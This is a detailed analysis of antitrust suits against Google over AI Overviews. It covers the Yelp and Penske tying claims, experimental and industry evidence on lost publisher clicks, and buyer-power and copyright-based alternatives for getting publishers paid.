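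Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen dismissed the first version of Yelp's tying claim in April 2025 because Google had introduced the boxes in 2007 and Yelp had brought the claim too late. Yelp then rewrote it around zero-click searches, in which people read the box and don't click on any result. She allowed the new version to proceed on 22 October 2025.

Courthouse News' *Yelp can proceed with 'tying' claim in antitrust case against Google* (2025) reports her most useful statement for Penske, that a tying claim can work even if the second product is "delivered automatically" with the first. Google shows users both OneBoxes and AI Overviews without their asking. She also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Google coerced users through its terms of service, which forbid them to tamper with the results page. According to MLex's *Yelp's US tying claim against Google survives motion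 to dismiss* (2025), she also found that Yelp had overcome the time-limit problem.

The reported rulings concern coercion, automatic delivery and timing, so they don't settle whether Search and AI Overviews are separate products, the question on which Penske lost. Penske's brief cites *Yelp* mainly on coercion, and not in the passage arguing that Search and AI Overviews are separate. Yelp also had an easier case to make on that point, because it has run a local search service since 2004, other companies offer similar ones, and Google has a popular one in Google Maps.

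The two judges' approaches are still hard to reconcile. Mehta's list of result types in *Helena* included specialised results, so his reasoning seems to defeat Yelp's claim too. Neither court binds the other, and their rulings go to different appeals courts. Van Keulen has since barred Google from disputing again that it has monopoly power in general search, according to PYMNTS, and Yelp's case is moving toward trial. A verdict for Yelp would give publishers a better precedent than a ruling on a complaint.

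Penske's case on coercion also has weaknesses. A printer buyer who has to buy the maker's ink spends money on it and so has less reason to buy ink elsewhere, but a person who doesn't want an AI Overview pays nothing for it and can scroll past it to click on *Variety*. Penske answered that people click less often when an overview appears, which it took as a sign that they had already consumed the overview. But some of those people may have been glad to have the answer, and people's use of a product they like is weak evidence that they were coerced.

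The Yelp order also recalls an earlier investigation that separated the design of Google's page from how Google got its material. In August 2012, Federal Trade Commission staff considered challenging Google for favouring its own services in search results and for copying content from sites such as Yelp. They called the favouring of its own services a close call and recommended against a case, because the changes to the results had partly improved Google's product. They thought the copying should be condemned as a "conditional refusal to deal" and found no efficiency that justified it. The Commission closed the investigation in January 2013 without suing, after Google made voluntary commitments. The staff's distinction supports the publishers' complaint about unpaid content more than Penske's tying claim.

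### Gemini, AI Mode and other ways to frame the claim

Mehta was more open to the idea that the Gemini chatbot is a separate product. He wrote in *Helena* that it "may very well be" one, because Google launched it to compete with ChatGPT, it does not appear on the results page, and people use chatbots for some things they don't use search engines for. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Publishers’ AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (2026) says the newspapers failed to establish that Search and either AI Overviews or Gemini are separate products, which is misleading about Gemini. Mehta rejected the tying claim involving Gemini because publishers don't buy its answers or receive any traffic from it.

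A claim about people who search would avoid that objection, but it would be hard to say that Google forces Gemini on them, because they can use Google Search without opening Gemini. AI Overviews do appear whether or not the user wants them, but they look like part of the search engine rather than a separate product.

AI Mode falls between the two. Penske cited it as proof that Google can supply AI answers without the ordinary results page. If Google began sending searchers to AI Mode automatically, a plaintiff could argue that Google was forcing a recognisably different product on them. But Google would probably describe the change as a further development of Search. Pichai's testimony that AI Mode would become a deeper part of Search suggests that the separate-product argument may become harder to make over time.

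Better evidence of demand would help a plaintiff, whichever product it chose. Publishers could commission a survey, without waiting for discovery, on whether people would turn AI Overviews off permanently if Google let them. Google's records could show how often people use the Web filter, how many have asked for an off switch and what it would cost to provide one. If millions of people wanted search without AI answers and Google had refused to offer it for reasons unrelated to quality or cost, Mehta's description of a single product would be much less convincing.

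A different plaintiff might also help. A tie usually does the most direct harm to a company that sells the second product, which here would be a rival AI answer service such as Perplexity. Penske had to argue that AI Overviews compete in online publishing, the market it had trouble defining. It cited a projection that publishers could lose up to $2 billion in advertising revenue. That is easily a substantial volume of commerce, but it does not show that a magazine article and an AI Overview belong in the same market.

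Singh instead proposes defining the products differently. Google acquires articles both to index them for search and to use them for AI, and she argues that these purposes are distinct. They are easier to separate than Search and AI Overviews. Search engines indexed pages for decades before anyone grounded AI answers in them, and OpenAI pays some publishers for AI uses although it has no comparable search engine to offer them. Google's June 2026 test of a separate switch also suggests that Google can include a page in ordinary results and leave it out of AI answers. But Google still acquires the content for both purposes, so the claim would depend on its power as a buyer.

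## Do AI Overviews reduce visits to publishers' sites?

Mehta assumed that the publishers had lost traffic, so they did not have to prove it in court. Two randomized experiments from 2026 have since found that people click through to other websites about 40% less often when an AI Overview appears. The overviews' share of a particular publisher's decline is much harder to measure, because people were also starting to use chatbots and Google was changing how it ranks pages.

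### Pew's record of what people clicked

The best-known early figures come from *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025 by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation. Pew recorded the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to results pages without an overview and 8% of visits to those with an overview. In about 1% of those visits, they clicked on a source cited in the overview. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

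Google said Pew had used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land reported. The objection has some substance, because overviews appear more often for long queries and for questions. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may be unlikely to click on anything even without an overview, so part of the gap between 15% and 8% could reflect the kind of search rather than the overview.

Pew's researchers later tried to allow for this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) by adjusting for the length and grammar of each query and for differences in how often people click. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when there was an overview. The researchers make no causal claim, since two queries of the same length and grammar can differ in many other ways.

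The researchers also probably misjudged whether some people had seen an overview, because they collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the panel had searched in March. Random mistakes of this kind usually make a difference between groups look smaller than it is.

### Two experiments that hid the overviews

An experiment can avoid the problem of query type by hiding the overview from some people at random. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension. For two weeks, 396 of them used Google as usual. The extension removed every AI Overview for another 374 people before they saw it and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 got AI Mode whenever they searched.

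Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches in the first two groups. On those searches, people made an average of 0.61 clicks to other websites when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when they saw it, a fall of 38%. The share of these searches that ended without a click to another site rose from 54% to 72%. Agarwal and Sen revised their estimate of the fall in clicks to 39.8% in June 2026, according to PPC Land. They counted clicks on the sources cited in the overview, so the estimate already accounts for traffic from citations.

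The two groups clicked about equally often on searches for which Google had no overview to show, where the extension changed nothing. It is therefore unlikely that the extension itself, or some difference between the groups, caused the result. The experiment also weakens Google's objection about query type, because when overviews were hidden, people clicked almost as often on searches that would have had one (0.61 clicks) as on other searches (0.66).

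Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. The first ordinary result lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12, so publishers whose pages rank well have the most to lose. Searches with an overview lower down showed no loss, but Google may put overviews there for different kinds of query, so moving them down would not necessarily restore the clicks.

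Agarwal and Sen also found that participants without overviews were as satisfied with Google as those with them, and said they found information just as easily. Over 95% of people in both groups had noticed no change or were unsure. Google could fairly reply that satisfaction scores can miss small benefits, since a person who saves half a minute on a search may not remember it two weeks later.

The experiment covered only desktop computer users who take paid surveys and agreed to let researchers track their browsing. It could not show whether people come to rely on overviews more over time. It also measured clicks to all outside websites, including shops and forums, so publishers may have lost more or less than the average.

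In August 2026, Stephanie Wang and colleagues published a similar experiment with 1,100 people. According to Lazuk's *Examining New Research* (2026), removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to a click on an outside site by 8.8 percentage points. Liu's *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) puts the effect in both experiments at about 40% on searches with an overview. Because the two teams used different participants and got nearly the same result, it is less likely to come from an error in one of the experiments.

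AI Mode probably reduces visits to websites more than AI Overviews do. In Wang's experiment, people who had only AI Mode for a week clicked through 18.8 percentage points less often, as Dobler (2026) reports in *Studie*, an article on a German web-design site. They visited news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia less, and trusted the information they found less. Their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points. Agarwal and Sen also found fewer clicks in AI Mode, but so many people in that group dropped out or bypassed the extension that they treat the result as exploratory.

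### English Wikipedia compared with German and French

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines changes in traffic over months, which a two-week experiment cannot show. It relies on the fact that Google introduced AI Overviews at different times in different countries. Google made the feature standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while the German and French editions have mostly European readers.

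Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and 531,000 with their French ones, and tracked visits from search engines from December 2023 to December 2024. They attributed to AI Overviews only the amount by which English traffic fell more than traffic in the other language, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that affected all editions equally, such as a worldwide move to chatbots, but not of anything that affected English readers more.

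English Wikipedia articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to German articles and 4.82% relative to French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The loss is much smaller than 40% partly because the average includes many searches that had no overview. Most of English Wikipedia's readers live outside the United States, and even American users saw overviews on only some searches. If the whole loss had come from American readers, it would have been about 13% of their search visits. Wikipedia may also lose a smaller share of its visits than other sites because AI Overviews cite it so often.

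The estimate depends on the comparison language. The estimated loss for English articles was 16.5% when they were compared with Japanese articles over a shorter period. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use that figure only to support the direction of the effect, because the Japanese audience differs more from the English one. Google disputes the measure of referrals they used, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

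### Publishers' own figures, and other causes of decline

Publishers and marketing firms have reported much larger losses, but their figures are harder to interpret. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the UK competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025, according to Abu-Fadel's *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (2026). A click-through rate is the share of a link's appearances in search results that lead to a click.

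Firms that track search rankings estimate losses by comparing the click-through rates of pages with and without an overview above them. Authoritas, a search analytics company, estimated in 2025 that a page ranked first could lose about 79% of its traffic from a query when an overview appears above it. Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026) put the average loss for top-ranking pages at 58%, up from 34.5% eight months earlier. Both firms sell services to companies worried about their search traffic. More importantly, they didn't control who saw an overview, so their estimates have the same problem with query type as Pew's.

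By contrast, Semrush, a competitor of Ahrefs, found that among queries with AI Overviews, the share of searches that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to AdExchanger. This may be because Google had begun showing overviews on more kinds of query, including some where people nearly always click. Such trends can therefore reflect which searches get an overview as well as how people respond to one.

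Total visits are closer to what publishers care about. Digital Content Next, Jason Kint's trade body, surveyed its members and found that visits from Google Search fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). One travel blog, The Planet D, closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Visits from Google Search fell by 34% between 2024 and 2025, with smaller publishers hit hardest, according to AllMind AI's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, which summarises data from Chartbeat, a company that measures publishers' audiences. Overall traffic to publishers fell by only 6%.

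A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI Overviews from the effects of other changes, and there were at least three. The first was Google's update to its ranking system in August 2024, three months after AI Overviews launched in the US. A page that drops from second place to eighth loses most of its clicks with or without an overview. The Professional Publishers Association, a UK trade body, tried to rule out this cause. Digiday reports that many of the association's members' brands saw click-through rates fall by 10% to 25% in a year even where their rankings were stable.

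Chatbots also reduce visits, because a person who asks ChatGPT may never use a search engine. One study found that wider access to ChatGPT's search feature cut the use of traditional search by 9.4%, according to PPC Land. Such a drop would lower a publisher's traffic even if people who use Google clicked just as often. This matters most for a company like Chegg, which had blamed ChatGPT for its troubles before AI Overviews existed.

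Interest in news has probably weakened too. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that visits to news sites fell after May 2024, both from search and from people who went straight to the site. An AI Overview cannot directly stop someone from typing in a newspaper's address, so at least part of the decline in news traffic must have another cause.

### What Google says about clicks

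Google's Elizabeth Reid responded in an August 2025 blog post that total clicks from Google Search to websites were roughly stable compared with a year earlier. She also said that the average quality of clicks was higher, meaning that people were less likely to go straight back to the results. A few weeks earlier, Sundar Pichai had told investors that AI Overviews were driving over 10% more queries of the types that show them, as quoted in *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025).

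A stable total is consistent with the experiments, because clicks per search can fall while the number of searches grows for other reasons, such as new users. Publishers can also lose visits that other sites gain, and Reid acknowledged that traffic was shifting toward forums, videos and podcasts. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI Overviews increased activity in Reddit communities.

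If AI Overviews make people search more, as Pichai's figure suggests, the extra searches could replace some of the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen found no significant effect on the number of searches, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 10% increase. Even with 10% more searches, at 0.38 clicks each, websites would get about 0.42 clicks for every original search, 31% below the 0.61 they got without overviews.

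There is less evidence on click quality. In an article on the revised experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked through stayed about as long, and left again about as often, whether or not they had been seeing overviews. Google compared clicks in 2025 with clicks a year earlier, so the two findings do not measure quite the same thing, but the experiment is the better test of what the overviews caused.

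Google's public statements did not include click counts, a breakdown by type of site, or a comparison of searches with and without an overview. Google could probably settle much of the dispute with an experiment, since it routinely tests changes to its results page on some of its users. Liu mentions a 2019 Google experiment in which a display much like a listing without its snippet cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. No comparable result for AI Overviews appears to be public.

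### Why so few sites have opted out

On 31 August 2026, Google opened its separate switch for AI features in Search to websites worldwide. One might expect many publishers to opt out if AI Overviews greatly reduce visits to their sites.

Liu found almost no sites that appeared to have opted out of AI Overviews in the first eleven weeks after the setting became available. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked in Google's top ten but had stopped appearing as sources in AI Overviews. Liu concentrated on sites that already blocked AI crawlers, because they seemed most likely to object. After one week, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of the 14,871 such sites with full records. By mid-November, the citation rate of sites that blocked Google's AI training had, if anything, risen slightly relative to that of sites that blocked no AI crawlers.

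Liu concludes that most sites had not been in AI Overviews against their will. That is a reasonable reading for many of them, but it is weak evidence on whether overviews reduce traffic. The experiments removed the overview from the page, whereas a publisher that opts out removes only its own material. The publisher still loses most of the traffic it would lose to the overview and also gives up the clicks from being cited, which is the race to the bottom that Penske described.

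Clicks on citations are few overall but can matter to a single site. They made up about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. Southern's *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (2026) describes a site that opted out as a test and estimated that AI features had been supplying 21% of its clicks from Google. After opting out, the site may have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings, but another small test, described in Schwartz's *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate* (2026), found that opting out reduced such clicks. Tests on one or two sites can't show which result is typical.

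### From a lower click rate to lost revenue

A hypothetical magazine illustrates how these percentages translate into money. Its links appear in Google's results 20 million times a month, and people would click on 5% of them without AI Overviews.

| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances in results per month | 20 million | Invented |
| Click-through rate without overviews | 5% | Invented |
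| Visits without overviews | 1,000,000 | 20 million × 5% |
| Share of searches with an overview | 42% | Agarwal and Sen |
| Clicks lost on those searches | 40% | Agarwal and Sen, rounded |
| Visits lost per month | 168,000 | 1,000,000 × 42% × 40% |
| Ad revenue per 1,000 page views | $8.99 to $30.81 | Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan |
| Ad revenue lost per month | about $1,500 to $5,200 | 168 × revenue per 1,000 |

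The magazine's click-through rate falls from 5% to 3% on searches with an overview, and from 5% to about 4.2% across all its searches. A headline could accurately report a drop of 40% or 2 percentage points for searches with an overview, or of 17% for all searches.

The magazine loses about $18,000 to $62,000 in advertising revenue over a year. The calculation assumes that each visitor would have viewed one page, that searches with an overview would otherwise have had the same click-through rate as those without one, and that the magazine's losses match the average. It leaves out subscriptions and affiliate sales, which bring in more than advertising for some publishers.

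Publishers' losses depend as much on the share of searches that show an overview as on the visits lost per overview. If overviews had appeared on 18% of searches, as Pew found in March 2025, the magazine would have lost 72,000 visits a month instead of 168,000. According to Liu, the web analytics company Similarweb put the US share at 43% in mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Publishers' losses could therefore have more than doubled in a year even if people responded to each overview as before.

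A lower click-through rate doesn't always mean fewer visits. If the magazine's links doubled their appearances to 40 million a month because Google was citing it in more overviews, and it still got a million visits, its rate would halve. In *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), the marketing agency Seer Interactive noticed this pattern among brands that AI Overviews cited. Their appearances had more than doubled while their clicks stayed flat.

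### Why this evidence could not decide the suits

Better data might have helped publishers most in the government's case. When Mehta refused to order an opt-out in September 2025, he wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the evidence now exists and that, although it came too late for that ruling, regulators abroad can still use it.

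Evidence of lost clicks would not have helped Penske or Chegg at the stage their suits reached. Mehta already assumed that they had suffered losses, and click data could not show the agreement or the separate product that he found missing. Agarwal and Sen say that their study does not establish an antitrust violation.

Even a well-documented loss to a publisher is not in itself harm to competition. The experiments measured what people click on, but not whether Google's conduct had made it harder for rival AI companies to challenge it.

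If the suits had gone to trial, Penske could have cited the experiments' satisfaction scores to dispute Google's claim to have built a better product. It could also have used the click figures to support its claim for damages from lost visits, but not from unpaid licence fees.

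## Antitrust arguments that remain: appeal, buyer power and a government case

Penske and Chegg could still get their evidence before a jury if they won an appeal or filed a better complaint. As of early December 2026, news outlets do not appear to have reported either step, though reporters can take weeks to notice a notice of appeal on a court docket. Andrew Bagley, the *Helena World*'s publisher, told the Courier-Herald in March that his group might appeal once its lawyers had reviewed the ruling. It is unclear whether the group appealed.

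A private litigant normally has 30 days from a final judgment to file a notice of appeal. Counted from the rulings, the deadline was 20 April for the newspapers and 30 October for Penske and Chegg. The period can start later, for example if a party promptly asks the judge to reconsider, and a judge can extend it briefly. Otherwise a party that misses the deadline loses its right to appeal.

Google had asked Mehta to dismiss the suits with prejudice. If he did, Penske and Chegg probably could not sue again over the same events, even with a new legal theory, because such a dismissal normally bars claims they could have brought the first time. Other publishers can still sue. They generally have four years to seek damages, and AI Overviews reached the US public in May 2024.

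### What the ruling binds

Mehta's decision binds the companies in the two suits, but no other judge has to follow it, because only appeals courts and the Supreme Court make binding precedent in the federal system. Another trial judge in Washington could let a similar complaint from Condé Nast proceed, and Mehta could change his mind in a later case. His opinion will still influence other judges, because few of them know Google's search business as well as he does.

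On appeal, the D.C. Circuit would decide for itself whether the complaints stated a valid legal claim. It defers much more to trial judges on findings of fact, which it overturns only if they are clearly wrong. That standard makes some of Google's arguments in the government's case harder to win. The court would also generally defer to a decision not to let the publishers amend their complaints again, unless that decision rested on a legal error.

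An appeal carries a risk for other publishers. If the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissals in a published opinion, its reasoning would bind every federal trial judge in Washington. A publisher with better evidence might prefer that Penske not appeal.

The outcome of the government's case could matter just as much. If the D.C. Circuit threw out the monopoly finding, a publisher would have to prove Google's power in search with its own experts and documents. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, gives Google's view that people use its search engine "because they want to, not because they’re forced to". She adds that Mehta discounted testimony from Apple and Mozilla, which said they chose Google for its quality.

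### Google as a dominant buyer

Madhavi Singh, an antitrust researcher at Yale, thinks publishers should challenge Google as a buyer of content. Two weeks after the dismissals, she argued that Mehta had rejected the plaintiffs' particular theories, "not every possible theory of harm". *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025), written while both suits were pending, sets out this argument more fully. Fiona Scott Morton is a Yale economist and a former chief economist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

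Their theory is about monopsony, the buyer's equivalent of monopoly. Suppose a region has one sugar refinery, which earns $60 from each tonne of beets before paying the farmers. Farmers would grow 100 tonnes if it paid them $60 a tonne, but only 80 tonnes at $45. By paying $45, the refinery gets fewer beets but keeps $15 on each tonne, or $1,200 in all. The farmers earn less, and shoppers get less sugar.

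US antitrust law protects sellers from some abuses of buyer power. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court let beet growers sue refiners who had allegedly agreed on what to pay them. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill was accused of bidding up log prices to ruin a competitor. The Court treated monopoly and monopsony as closely related and applied similar legal standards to both. But the first case involved alleged collusion among buyers, and the accused sawmill won the second.

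Singh and Scott Morton begin with a market in which publishers supply pages for search indexes. They argue that Google is the main buyer in this market because it is the main seller of search, with 89.2% of US queries. A publisher that dislikes Google's terms cannot replace the traffic it gets from Google with traffic from Bing or DuckDuckGo.

As evidence of this dependence, Singh and Scott Morton cite a Reuters Institute study in which 79% of leading US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers but only 36% used the Google-Extended setting to refuse AI uses by Google. Google had said that the setting would not affect a site's place in Search, and they infer that publishers did not believe this. The study offers two other possible reasons for the gap, that ChatGPT was better known and that OpenAI's crawler came out first.

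They challenge a tie imposed by a buyer, in which Google will index an article only if it may also use the article for AI. They treat indexing and AI use as separate products because OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others have licensed content for AI use alone. Google's internal documents also show that it considered letting publishers refuse training or grounding while staying in Search.

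Another document shows that honouring publishers' opt-outs would have removed about 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens (pieces of words) in one body of training data, so Google had a substantial reason not to apply the opt-outs more widely. Singh and Scott Morton conclude from the figure that half of publishers opted out, but that does not follow, because a few large publishers can account for a great deal of text.

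On this theory, publishers lose both licence fees and visits. Singh and Scott Morton expect grounding to bring in more fees than training in the long run, because a company can train on an article once but must retrieve fresh material each time it grounds an answer. These repeated uses can be counted and charged for. Like Penske, they expect original reporting to decline. They add that AI models will get worse as more of their training text comes from other models.

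### How the theory avoids the failed claims

The table compares this theory with the reasons Mehta gave for rejecting the earlier ones.

| Problem in the earlier suits | Answer under the buyer-power theory | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Google had not agreed to send traffic | Google controls whether it indexes a page, and tying requires a condition, not an exchange of promises | Is allowing Googlebot to crawl a sale? |
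| Publishers were not harmed in the search market | They lose money as sellers in the content market | Did Google also harm competition in that market? |
| Search and AI Overviews are one product | The two products are two uses of an article | Do two uses of an article count as two products? |
| Google was the one buying the content | The claim treats Google as the buyer | Does tying law cover a buyer's demands? |

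The theory starts from one of Mehta's objections. He had faulted the *Helena* newspapers for alleging a tie in which Google was the buyer, and Singh says that Google's role as the buyer is the problem. But Mehta also wrote that Google generally does not pay to crawl the web, in money or in traffic. A court that took this to mean there was no purchase could reject the theory before reaching the other questions.

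There is also little legal authority beyond *Betaseed*, the sugar-beet case that Penske cited, for condemning a tie imposed by a buyer. Singh and Scott Morton adapt their test for coercion from *Jefferson Parish*, in which the hospital was a seller.

### Can a price of zero be too low?

The zero price for indexing does not show by itself that Google forced the price down, because small search engines pay nothing either.

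Singh and Scott Morton do not object to the original arrangement, which they call symbiotic, but they argue that Google now takes more from publishers and sends them fewer visits, so the effective price it pays them has fallen. Similarly, an employer who adds an hour to the working day without raising the day's wages has cut hourly pay.

This comparison again assumes an exchange of pages for visits, which Mehta would not recognise. If Google never agreed to send visits in return for pages, a fall in visits is not a cut in publishers' compensation. AI licences would be a better benchmark for a publisher, since other companies pay for AI uses and Google mostly does not, though it has some deals, including one with Reddit.

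But licence fees may reflect legal risk as well as competition. An AI company might pay a newspaper to avoid a copyright suit, and Singh and Scott Morton themselves say that some companies began signing deals under regulatory and reputational pressure. If courts decide that training needs no permission, the competitive price of training rights could be close to zero. Fees for grounding are a safer benchmark because publishers can withhold fresh pages from companies that do not pay. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which manages web traffic for many sites, introduced a system that lets those sites charge AI crawlers for access.

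### Defining the market and Google's share of it

When the alleged market power belongs to a buyer, a court asks where the sellers could go if that buyer offered worse terms. *Variety* and a bus company could therefore be in the same market for indexing, because neither has a good alternative to Google. If the test is competition for readers, a market for publishers' content looks as ill-defined as the online publishing market that Mehta rejected, because film reviews, physics solutions and bus timetables do not compete for the same readers.

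Google's share as a buyer is harder to measure. A farmer who sells a tonne of beets to one refinery cannot sell it to another, so a refinery's share of purchases is some evidence of its power. But a publisher can let Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo copy the same page. Google's 89.2% is its share of users' searches, not of the pages that search engines obtain.

Singh and Scott Morton write in one passage that a court has already found that Google has monopsony power, but Mehta found only that it has monopoly power as a seller of search. His remarks about publishers' dependence on Google make monopsony power plausible, but a plaintiff would still have to prove it. Google is one of several buyers of content for AI, so a monopsony claim would have to rest on its power over indexing.

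### Unfair terms and harm to rivals

Singh and Scott Morton acknowledge that US law generally does not prohibit a monopolist from exploiting the companies it deals with. Section 2 requires conduct that excludes competitors. This is probably the hardest requirement for their theory to meet, because a publisher can give an article to Google and still license it to OpenAI.

They answer that Google's terms give it a cost advantage, which makes it harder for rival search engines to catch up. This is not convincing for ordinary search, since those rivals can usually index the same pages for free, but it is more convincing for AI companies that pay for content. If a rival spent $50 million on licences and answered 10 billion questions in a year, it would pay half a cent per answer that Google does not. A plaintiff would need real figures like these, and evidence of what the rival earns and spends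 on each answer, to show that the difference holds the rival back.

Google would also argue that AI Overviews benefit users. Singh and Scott Morton, citing *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), say that a benefit in one market cannot excuse harm in another. They also cite *Telecor v. Southwestern Bell* (2002), in which an appeals court held that harm to the owners of pay-phone sites was enough, without proof that callers were harmed. But in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court considered merchants and cardholders together because a card payment involves both at once. Google could argue that courts should consider publishers and searchers together for the same reason. Singh and Scott Morton reply that someone who reads an AI Overview and never clicks has no transaction with the publisher.

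They concede that many users like the product. In one survey they cite, 70.6% of people thought Google Search was as good as or better than it was before AI Overviews, while 36.6% would turn the feature off. The 36.6% figure could help a plaintiff with a claim like Penske's, which lacked evidence of how many people wanted search without AI answers.

Google could again invoke the right to refuse a deal, and a plaintiff could answer, as Penske did, that the claim concerns a condition. The remedy would affect how well that answer worked. Singh and Scott Morton consider letting publishers opt in to each use, allowing limited collective bargaining, and having a court or regulator set prices. An opt-in would avoid one of the Supreme Court's worries in *Trinko*, that a judge would have to choose a price.

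Google also weakened the claim when it made its separate switch for AI features available worldwide on 31 August. A new plaintiff could seek damages for the period before the switch. To get an order changing Google's current conduct, the plaintiff would have to show that the switch doesn't cover important uses or that using it carries a penalty in Search.

### The case for leaving publishers' pay to copyright law

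*Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a 2026 white paper from the think tank International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues that antitrust law is the wrong way to get publishers paid. It accepts, however, that the evidence of lost traffic is better than it was in older disputes over news snippets, when publishers' complaints of free riding had little consistent support.

ICLE describes three situations in which publishers could lose readers to AI summaries but would have little basis for an antitrust claim:

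- A new AI company with no market power offers the summaries.
- Google offers them in a separate product, such as the Gemini chatbot, and is not dominant in that market.
- Google licenses content from a few publishers it considers valuable and leaves out the rest.

ICLE says the dispute in each case is mainly about whether the AI company needed permission and on what terms. Those are copyright questions that courts have not settled. If an antitrust court ordered payment before courts settle them, it would assume that publishers had something Google was obliged to buy.

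That is a serious objection to using antitrust law to set a price. ICLE's examples are weaker evidence that publishers can never have an antitrust claim, because the law often forbids a monopolist from doing what a smaller company may do. In the second example, Google's power in search would still matter if Google indexed only publishers who also supplied Gemini.

Singh and Scott Morton also argue that compliance with one body of law does not excuse a violation of another. In *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that federal regulation did not exempt an electricity company from antitrust law. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), it condemned some of the terms on which film studios licensed their copyrighted films. A court could likewise forbid Google's condition without deciding whether training infringes copyright, though leaving that question open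 would make it much harder to calculate unpaid licence fees.

ICLE thinks antitrust authorities should instead protect rival AI companies. Google can put its own answers above the ordinary results, while a company that runs only a chatbot has no comparable way to reach people as they search. ICLE thinks Google could use this advantage to defend its search engine against assistants that might replace it. Singh, in *The Antitrust Case Against AI Overviews*, describes Google as trying to avoid becoming redundant, so the two sides partly agree about its motive.

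ICLE's alternative would not be easy to litigate either. ICLE describes the concern as Google tying AI Overviews to Search, but Mehta has held that these are one product. A rival would have a more direct injury than Penske and could challenge the results page's design under Section 2 without calling it a tie, but it would still need evidence that the design keeps competitors out. ICLE itself urges caution, noting that ChatGPT and Claude have grown without a search engine behind them.

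### Did the suits fail because of how lawyers wrote them?

Daryl Lim, an associate dean at Penn State Dickinson Law, was more optimistic about antitrust claims after the *Helena* ruling. The school's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim comments on Google AI antitrust litigation* summarises his April comments to The Capitol Forum. He said Mehta dismissed the case because of defects in the complaint, including standing, market definition and the way the newspapers framed the tie. In his view, Mehta had not rejected the underlying theory of harm.

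Lim was right about much of *Helena*. The newspapers' figure for Google's share of online news was a drafting failure, and their lawyers admitted another in the tying claim. But Mehta's view that publishers are not participants in the search market is a legal conclusion, and a better-written complaint might not change it.

Lim also thought that Penske's reciprocal dealing theory might fit the judge's reasoning better, but Mehta rejected it five months later. That does not refute Lim's general point, since the September ruling also found the allegations insufficient. However, not every pleading failure can be fixed by redrafting. A plaintiff can clarify a vague market definition that way, but redrafting does not help if there was no agreement with Google.

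### Why Singh wants the government to sue

Singh thinks a case this large and untested suits government enforcers better than private plaintiffs. Unlike a publisher, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony before they file a complaint, so they could investigate how Google decided on its terms without first surviving a motion to dismiss. They also do not have to show antitrust standing, a requirement that defeated much of the *Helena* case.

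A government suit over publishers' content would also avoid the mismatch that troubled Mehta in 2025, when he refused to order an opt-out for a violation that concerned distributors. If a court found Google's terms for publishers illegal, an opt-out would be an obvious remedy.

The agencies would still have to prove that Google harmed competition, so their investigative powers would not be enough if they could show only that Google's terms were unfair. The FTC has also passed up a related case before, when it closed its investigation into Google's copying of content from sites such as Yelp.

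Publishers could wait a long time to benefit from a new government case. The Justice Department's search case is more than six years old and still on appeal. A new case would not normally win damages for publishers, but it could help them sue later. Federal law generally pauses the deadline for related private claims while a government case is pending and lets private plaintiffs use a final government victory as evidence.

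### Other pending antitrust suits

Yelp's suit in California is the pending case most likely to produce a useful precedent about Google's results page. It is mainly about local search, but Yelp's revised claim also concerns searches that end without a click.

Publishers' lawsuits against Google over advertising technology are further along. Gannett, the *Daily Mail* and a certified class of website publishers have asked a federal judge in New York not to let Google postpone a scheduled trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. They argue that the Justice Department's victory in Virginia is strong and that Google's appeal will not disrupt their case.

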